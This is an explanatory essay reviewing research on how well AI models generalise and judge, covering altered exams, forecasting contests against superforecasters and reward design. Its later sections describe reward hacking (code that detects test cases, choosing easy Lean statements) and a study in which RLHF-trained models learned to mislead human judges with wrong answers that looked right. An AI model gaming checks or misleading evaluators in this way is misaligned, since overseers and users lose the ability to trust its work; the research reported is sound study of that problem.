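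All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79%, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 fell furthest, from 81% to 43%. Every model was told to reason step by step, so that instruction alone can't explain why the first two lost less. Their training in reasoning may explain it, but the models differ in many other ways too.

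Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine is the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned its way to the answer should not have lost accuracy. But the substitution also changes the task. Someone who is only fairly sure of the diagnosis can pick the best option on the original exam, but has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong on the altered one. No doctors took the altered exam, so we don't know how many points a well-trained person would have lost. The sample is also small, and R1's drop amounts to six questions. The study is good evidence that exam scores overstated how well the models of early 2025 would cope with a changed format, but weaker evidence about why they lost accuracy.

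### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can separate a model's immediate judgment from what it can work out in writing by making it answer at once. Ryan Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), using 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. For Anthropic's models, he started the reply with the word "Answer:", so the model had to write the number next. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right this way, and 91% when allowed 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

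The immediate answers were better than one would expect from simple recall. In one problem, the police handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, and the model must count the ways to do it. Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 105 (7 × 5 × 3), without writing out any reasoning, though Greenblatt had repeated the question five times in the prompt. It did not correctly count the eight three-digit multiples of 11 that read the same backwards.

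Repeating the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and so did padding the prompt with meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This is plausibly because the network processes every token of the prompt, so extra tokens let it do more calculations in parallel. Written reasoning lets it carry out a longer sequence of steps, which extra prompt tokens don't, and this may be why reasoning helped so much more.

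In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt also estimated how hard a problem Opus 4.5 could solve without reasoning. The model solved half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor about three and a half minutes, and this figure had been doubling every nine months. The human times are the model's own estimates, so the exact number is uncertain. Still, the trend suggests that a limit measured on one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

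### Whether reasoning helps with unfamiliar tasks

On some tests, reasoning has closed the gap. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested models from December 2023, August 2024 and June 2025 on true-or-false logic problems. The 2023 models usually wrote just "True" or "False", and did better if the prompt taught them a method. The 2024 models wrote about a hundred times as much without being asked. Of the 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got nearly every problem right.

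The same thing happened a little later with trick questions. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, was designed so that ordinary people would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers used to say on its website that this was better than every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

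Experiments with made-up rules give less favourable results, at least for small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When problems stated an invented rule that contradicted a real one, accuracy fell from 75% to 41% for the larger model and from 64% to 36% for the smaller. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models applied the real rule they had memorised instead of the invented one, even when they wrote out their steps.

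*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that more capable models did much better on one kind of question about changed inputs than on another. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input. In the easier kind of question, we know the hidden number is 7 and have to work out what happens when the input changes to 5. In the harder kind, we know only that the program turned 3 into 10, and we have to find the hidden number before we can work out what the program would have produced from 5. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the easier kind in code, but got fewer than half of the harder kind right. Models without training in reasoning mostly scored below 10% on the harder kind when the code contained a certain type of loop, although they could exceed 70% on the easier kind.

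The second kind of question may be rarer in training data, but it also takes more steps, which makes it harder for anyone. Unless the two kinds are matched for number of steps, we can't tell how much of this result comes from unfamiliarity.

### Reasoning as computation or as habit

These experiments don't settle whether written reasoning is direct computation or another learned habit. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that language models rely entirely on intuition, which in their view fails on anything truly new. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect scores in logic. But reasoning did not make the models compute reliably either, since o1 decoded unlikely messages less accurately than likely ones and the small models did not apply the invented rules.

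A chain of reasoning is better thought of as a long series of amortized judgments. The network still produces each token in a single pass, but each pass can use the tokens already produced. A problem that is unfamiliar as a whole may then break up into familiar steps. For example, probably no document on the internet contains the words "pelican teapot seventeen" in a cipher with a shift of 12, but moving one letter back twelve places is a small task, and the model only has to repeat it. In such cases reasoning extends the range of problems the network can solve, much as repeated steps of Newton's method improve a poor first guess at a square root.

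This account also suggests where reasoning will fail. A single step may be unfamiliar, or the model may choose the wrong series of steps, as the small models did when they applied the real rule. The model's tendency to produce likely text may also distort a step it could otherwise do. McCoy and colleagues think that o1's errors could arise this way, or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning and favours one with a more plausible answer. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 50 steps of a problem right only about 60% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

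A system can avoid much of this by handing the steps to an ordinary program. In the logic experiment, the researchers connected small language models to Z3, a program that solves logical problems exactly. The combined systems matched the nearly perfect scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and they beat a much larger DeepSeek model while using about a fifth as much computation. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest letting models run Python code. The model still has to translate the problem into code, and it can make mistakes. After that, the program computes the answer, so how likely the answer is no longer matters.

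Familiarity may still matter for the newest models, despite their high scores on the old tests. o1's performance on common and rare tasks differed only when the tasks were harder. A 2026 model that solves short ciphers easily could show the same difference on longer or more unusual tasks.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures among tasks that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).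 Earlier tests, such as GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), had used variations too, but Kelly and colleagues also asked every question several times.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly every time, the five averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and the worst of the 18 scored far lower.

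Each family has four questions, each asked four times, so a model must give 16 correct answers to get the whole family right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would do this in about 61% of families. The actual figure was 86%, so the errors must have been concentrated in particular families. Each model is unreliable on a few kinds of easy question, and an average score over all the questions does not show this.

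The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and reviewers agreed that the failure would look absurd. We therefore can't infer much from the scores about how often models fail on the simple questions people ordinarily ask. People would also make occasional mistakes if they had to repeat a simple task, such as counting mugs, sixteen times.

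Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found an even larger gap with images that have to be searched carefully, for instance to count the loops in a tangle. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 such problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%.

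The likely reason is that a model converts an image into numbers before it starts to write, then reasons from those numbers. If the numbers don't record which strand of a tangle passes over which, more writing can't recover that information. KataGo had a similar problem when its search repeatedly relied on the network that had misjudged the position. A tool that lets the model enlarge part of the original image might help, because it would supply new information.

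Asking the same question repeatedly does not reveal every weakness. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models can trace changes on land from four decades of satellite images, asked 226 questions three times each. Some of the results were:

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
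| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

For the two weakest models in the table, most errors appeared on some attempts but not others, so a user who asked twice would often notice a disagreement. Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, but when it missed a question at least once, it usually missed it every time. If it also gave the same wrong answer each time, asking again would only have made the user more confident. The lens model implies this drawback of consistency, which may grow as models improve.

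The test also separated questions about reading maps from questions a model could answer by calculating from recorded values. Requiring three correct answers out of three lowered the six leading models' scores by 6.8 points on the map questions and 2.4 points on the calculation questions.

### Unknown training data

The main weakness of nearly all these experiments is that the researchers didn't know what the models had been trained on. Wu and colleagues had no count of training examples, so they relied on the general knowledge that base 9 is rarer than base 10 in ordinary text. They never claimed that their models hadn't seen base 9. A model's developer may also have generated millions of practice problems in unusual bases, and no outsider would know.

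This makes both outcomes of an altered task hard to interpret. If accuracy falls, the altered version may be unfamiliar or simply harder. If it doesn't, the model may have learned a general procedure, or its training data may have included the altered version. The second possibility becomes more likely every year, because researchers publish their tests and developers train on what they find online. So if a gap disappeared between 2023 and 2026, models may now generalise better, their training may cover more tasks, or both. The difference doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to use a model on similar tasks, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will do on something nobody has tested.

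Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has memorised a test. Greenblatt first tried several well-known collections of competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of them with no written reasoning, and it solved the hard ones as often as the easy ones. A model that was working the answers out should solve fewer of the hard problems, so he concluded that it had seen many of the answers. He therefore assembled his own collection from more obscure problems, and he doesn't make it easily available.

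Researchers now commonly keep test questions secret. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead use a medical test that can generate new questions whenever the old ones have leaked. Both methods prevent a model from memorising particular questions, but neither shows how many similar questions it was trained on. The only way to control that is to train a model on known data, as researchers did with chess positions and tropical cyclones. Only the developer of a leading language model could do this for that model, and it would be very expensive.

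Previously unsolved problems are an important exception, because their solutions can't have been in any training data. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress, made in 2026 with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Results like this show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. But a proof checker lets mathematicians discard every failed attempt, so they can't infer from one success how often a model's first answer to a new problem is right.

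## Forecasting contests: judgment where outcomes are hard to predict

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, whereas a proof checker can reject a bad proof at once. Forecasts of politics and of individual lives are also the hardest test of the validity condition. If the available cues are only weakly related to the outcome, more data and a larger model should help little.

### Political experts and superforecasters

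In Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, which ran for about two decades, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics estimated the probabilities of future events. Their long-range forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, so Kahneman and Klein called the task "simply impossible". They offered a thought experiment in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would then have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

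The thought experiment shows that some events depend on things nobody could have known about, but not that all political questions do. Some of Tetlock's own results suggest otherwise. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends beat the experts, which could not happen reliably if there were no valid cues. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead, so their shorter-range forecasts must have been better than chance.

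Tetlock's next project tested shorter-range forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament with questions that mostly resolved within a year, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, entered thousands of volunteers. The team randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability and some to groups that shared information. The course and the groups both improved accuracy. Each year the team named the top 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them were still in the top group a year later. Working in teams probably helped them stay there, but only about 2% would have stayed by luck alone.

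Most of the superforecasters were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. A later tournament, in 2022, compared superforecasters with specialists in subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Political events are therefore somewhat predictable months ahead, and people can learn to predict them, but nobody has shown that this is true over decades.

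### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

The best test of whether more data helps comes from sociology. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study of American children born around 2000. The study had recorded 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. Research teams received these variables and, for half the families, six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction from the home and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The teams had to predict these outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

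The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored each entry on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Three variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

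The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. They also failed on the same families, typically those with unusually high or low grades or those that had been evicted. We would expect this if the cues were weak and every competent method had found what little information they contained. But every team had the same data, so a shortage of examples could have limited them all in the same way.

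Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, separate these explanations. When several children have identical answers to every question in the data, any algorithm must give them the same prediction. If their grades differ, some error is unavoidable, which the paper calls irreducible error. The remaining error, called learning error, arises when the algorithm misjudges the average grade of such a group. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables could reduce irreducible error, but they would also increase the number of possible combinations of answers, which might make the averages harder to learn.

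To find out what the data had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. Another student, Hennessey, had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. But they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her grades averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. Charles moved to the basement after the researchers had recorded the last variable, so no algorithm could have used that information. A better question might have captured Hennessey's situation.

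We can't tell from the interviews how much of the total error each cause produced. People who know an outcome can usually find an event that seems to explain it, but a student with good grades may have had a basement and video games too. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

*Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports on a newer contest with far more cases, in which teams tried to predict who would have a child, using population registers with 4 million people for training. The best model, a combination of decision trees, scored 0.59 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed births and false predictions. A transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, so the larger and more flexible models did no better than an older method. In a parallel contest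 that used surveys, the models did little better than a formula based on whether people said they intended to have children. Two models did much worse when the researchers removed those answers, even though they still had thousands of other facts about each person.

### Google Flu Trends and the latest observation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, but that a simple rule can do as well or better under real uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle.

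Gigerenzer's favourite example is Google Flu Trends. Starting in 2008, it used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google's engineers had chosen the search terms by testing 450 million models. The system missed the start of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual season. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that after Google revised the system, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Gigerenzer, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues later compared the system with the simple rule of assuming that this week's rate of doctor visits equals the latest official figure. The rule's average error was about half that of Google Flu Trends.

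The simple rule and Google's system differed in more than complexity. The rule used official counts of doctor visits, while Google's system estimated them from searches. Lazer and colleagues found that the official figures beat Google's estimates, but that combining the two beat either alone, so the searches did contain useful information. The rule also adjusted with each new figure, whereas Google revised its model only occasionally. Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou showed in 2015 that a fairly complex model could do much better than Google's if it was refitted regularly and used both searches and recent official figures.

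The flu example is good evidence for updating often and for checking a complex model against a trivial one, but weak evidence that complexity is harmful in a changing world. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the most complex entries beat the simple formula, though only slightly. Applying the principle, like applying the validity condition, also requires a way to measure stability in advance.

### Testing language models on the future

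Contests for language models usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

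The quickest way to test a model is to use questions whose answers are already known, but the model may have read the answers in training or may find them through a search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used past questions to argue that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the median superforecaster, and notes that the researchers themselves found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested the system on future events, but that test had only 64 questions and no superforecasters.

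ForecastBench, a continuing contest whose creators include Tetlock, avoids leaked answers by asking only about events that have not yet happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which included 17 language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best model 0.122. That model had been given the predictions of a crowd of forecasters or traders. The best model without them scored 0.136.

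In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they can't be compared directly with those of the first round. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

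Half of the questions in each round, such as whether a share price or an economic indicator will rise, come from databases. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers the second half a better test of judgment because the questions often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too.

### What the human scores leave out

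Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update. The institute had also acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. The contest shows that today's systems do about as well as superforecasters did under those conditions, once the scores are adjusted for different questions.

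Good Judgment also raised the possibility that models were copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), calculated that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than that. Superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. These two came closest to demonstrably beating the market, but after correcting for the number of entries tested, Dominus found that none had done so.

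ForecastBench also ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. This shows how much a forecasting score can depend on information that other people have already worked out. The result doesn't apply to Cassi's system, because these models lacked the search tools of the leading entries.

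### Fresh human opponents

Metaculus, a forecasting website, recruits new forecasts from people for each of its contests between humans and AI "bots". In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into one and compared the two on every question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference for each contest, in which a negative number means that the professionals did better:

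| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed nearly the whole gap. Individual people still had an edge, but it was shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and only four did in summer. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament open to both people and bots (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

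Better models are probably part of the reason, but how bots gather information may also matter. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which give different models the same basic prompt and a news summary. At least one of them had reached the top ten in every earlier contest, but none did in spring 2026. The winner that spring ran several kinds of research in parallel before forecasting. Adding more bots to a combined forecast helped only up to a point. In summer, a combination of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

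Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. Contests have to be short if the organisers want results while the models are still current, so they don't test forecasts ten or twenty years ahead. Language models have caught up with people on the kind of question that Tetlock's tournament already showed to be partly predictable. There is no evidence that people or models have skill on the questions that Kahneman and Klein called impossible to forecast.

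### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasts of experimental results can also be checked against a clear answer. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which people read different messages and then answered questions. They asked GPT-4 to predict participants' responses and used its predictions to calculate the effect of each message. In their 2024 preprint, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. For experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, it was 0.90, so the model can't simply have been reproducing published results. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

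*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often predicted such effects more reliably than human experts. A high correlation means that the model could tell strong messages from weak ones, but not that it predicted the sizes of the effects correctly, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The review also cites a study of economic field experiments in which models predicted outcomes but had blind spots, particularly where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

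Practice on similar cases helps models predict human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the distribution of its predicted answers was 26% closer to that of people's answers than before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

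A model can predict the result of an experiment on human behaviour but not a teenager's grades. The experiment measures an average over hundreds or thousands of people, so the accidents in their lives largely cancel out. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ greatly. Validity again depends on the question asked, just as it differs between valuing a company and predicting its share price.

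### Whether validity belongs to the world

Kahneman and Klein treated validity as a property of the environment, but in practice it also depends on which cues the forecaster can get. The ForecastBench models forecast the same events with and without a price in the prompt, and they were moderately good with it and nearly useless without it. A search tool can therefore raise validity for a model, just as a better question about Hennessey's mother might have raised it for the teams.

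Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody can declare an outcome unpredictable, because a failed forecast shows only that it was unpredictable from the information and methods used. Error that looks irreducible today may disappear when somebody measures something new. This is a fair objection to calling long-range politics a zero-validity environment based on one group of experts. But forecasters could also use the argument to excuse any failure, by blaming a cue that nobody has measured yet. And some cues don't exist yet when the forecast is made, such as Charles's move to the basement, which happened after he was nine.

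The claim becomes testable again if we specify what information is available and how far ahead the forecast looks. With the survey data available at age nine, no method predicted grades at 15 well. With news and market prices, the best AI systems forecast events a few months away about as well as skilled people do. They did this partly by learning to find and combine cues that those people already had, so their success is better evidence that the systems' skill improved than that the events are more predictable than previously thought. A system that consistently beat both the market and well-informed superforecasters on the same questions would be evidence of greater predictability.

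## Training experiments: quick, slow and misleading feedback

Kahneman and Klein's practice condition requires feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal. Forecasters may wait months to learn whether they were right, while a chess program can finish a game in seconds. It is hard to tell whether speed or clarity matters more for people, because no hospital would deliberately give its nurses false blood test results for years. Engineers control the feedback a network gets, so they can vary it and measure what the network learns.

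### Rewards from an automatic check

Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes next-token prediction, the first stage of a language model's training, as a type of imitation learning. The feedback at this stage shows what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem to solve and a reward for success. The reward is verifiable if a program can check whether the model succeeded, for instance by comparing its answer with an answer key or running its code against tests.

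The model typically writes several answers to each problem. If it writes eight and two are correct, the program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. An automatic procedure adjusts the network to make the tokens in the correct answers slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. People similarly stop improving when practice no longer challenges them.

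The program usually checks only the result, so an argument with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. So does code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

### Rewards from preferences

No program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so for tasks like this developers ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. It gives each answer a score, r, and a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns two scores into a prediction:

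probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A's score is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also use another language model to make the comparisons.

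This uses the judge's choice as a substitute for the quality the developers want, and the reward model as a substitute for the judge.

### The claim that AI improves where answers are easy to check

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable at all and easy to check. Sudoku is a good example, because solving a puzzle takes a while but anyone can check the solution at a glance. Diets are the opposite. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is healthy. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

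- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in *Verifiability* in November of that year. He argued that progress on a task depends on how far an AI system can practise it. The system needs to be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. On tasks that don't allow this, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to generalise, so Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag.

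Wei supports the claim with the history of AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and have been solved by AI. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. We would therefore see a long list of solved, easily checked benchmarks even if AI had improved just as fast at tasks that are hard to check, because hardly anyone would have measured its progress on those.

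Some easily checked tasks have also been hard to learn, as Nim was for Zhou and Riis's program. Wei could reasonably reply that the reward was too noisy, because self-play gave the program some wrong feedback. But then a clear final result isn't enough to make a task checkable in his sense.

Karpathy's list of tasks on which AI improves quickly includes mathematics, code and increasing the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure viewing time exactly and a network can learn to increase it, but many viewers don't want it to.

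### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Mathematics comes close to Wei's ideal, because mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Soon afterwards, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose.

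About 45% of the manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no such code. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs. Lean rejects a step with a wrong sign, but one error in one release is too little evidence to compare error rates with and without Lean.

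Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this is the statement the mathematician had in mind. Xena illustrates the difference with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The attempt looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake would be worse, because it could make the statement trivially easy to prove. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one of these, the paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary.

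If developers rewarded a model for any statement and proof that Lean accepts, the model could earn the reward by choosing easy statements. Lean's check is therefore useful only if someone else decides what the model has to prove.

Researchers have also used mathematics problems to test whether rewards have to be correct. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a Qwen model on such problems but rewarded it at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did not work on models from other families, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that Qwen had memorised much of the test. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards had apparently drawn out what the model had already learned. The result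 is therefore weaker evidence against the practice condition than it may look, because a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the feedback.

### Whether the skill carries over

Most judgments people want help with have no answer key. Researchers can't easily test whether skill carries over to such tasks, because they need a way to mark the answers. In practice they use tasks that developers left out of training, or tasks where the answer arrives late.

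Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains. The researchers then trained one model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. It often lost general abilities after imitating worked solutions, but did well in other domains too after reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Imitation changed the network's internal activity much more, which may be why it did more damage. The researchers could mark the answers in all the other domains, which included science questions and following instructions.

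The forecasting contests are a harder case, because the outcomes arrive months later. Language models nearly caught up with professional forecasters while developers were training them intensively on mathematics and code. Reasoning skills from that training may have carried over to forecasting, but developers can also train models on past forecasting questions whose answers are already known, and the best forecasting systems gained a lot from better search. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, reinforcement learning did not teach small models to follow invented rules, which is some evidence against skills carrying over.

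The evidence therefore supports some carry-over between tasks that require similar reasoning, but nobody has shown that practice in mathematics gives a model good judgment about matters such as hiring.

### Learning to win approval

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether rewards based on human approval teach a model to be right or only to seem right. They used these rewards to train fairly small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. The trained models wrote code that was harder to read, and their faulty programs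 could still pass the simple tests people tried.

The judges made more mistakes because the answers had changed in ways that hid the errors, not because the judges had become less careful. People with more time would have caught more of the errors, and the models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

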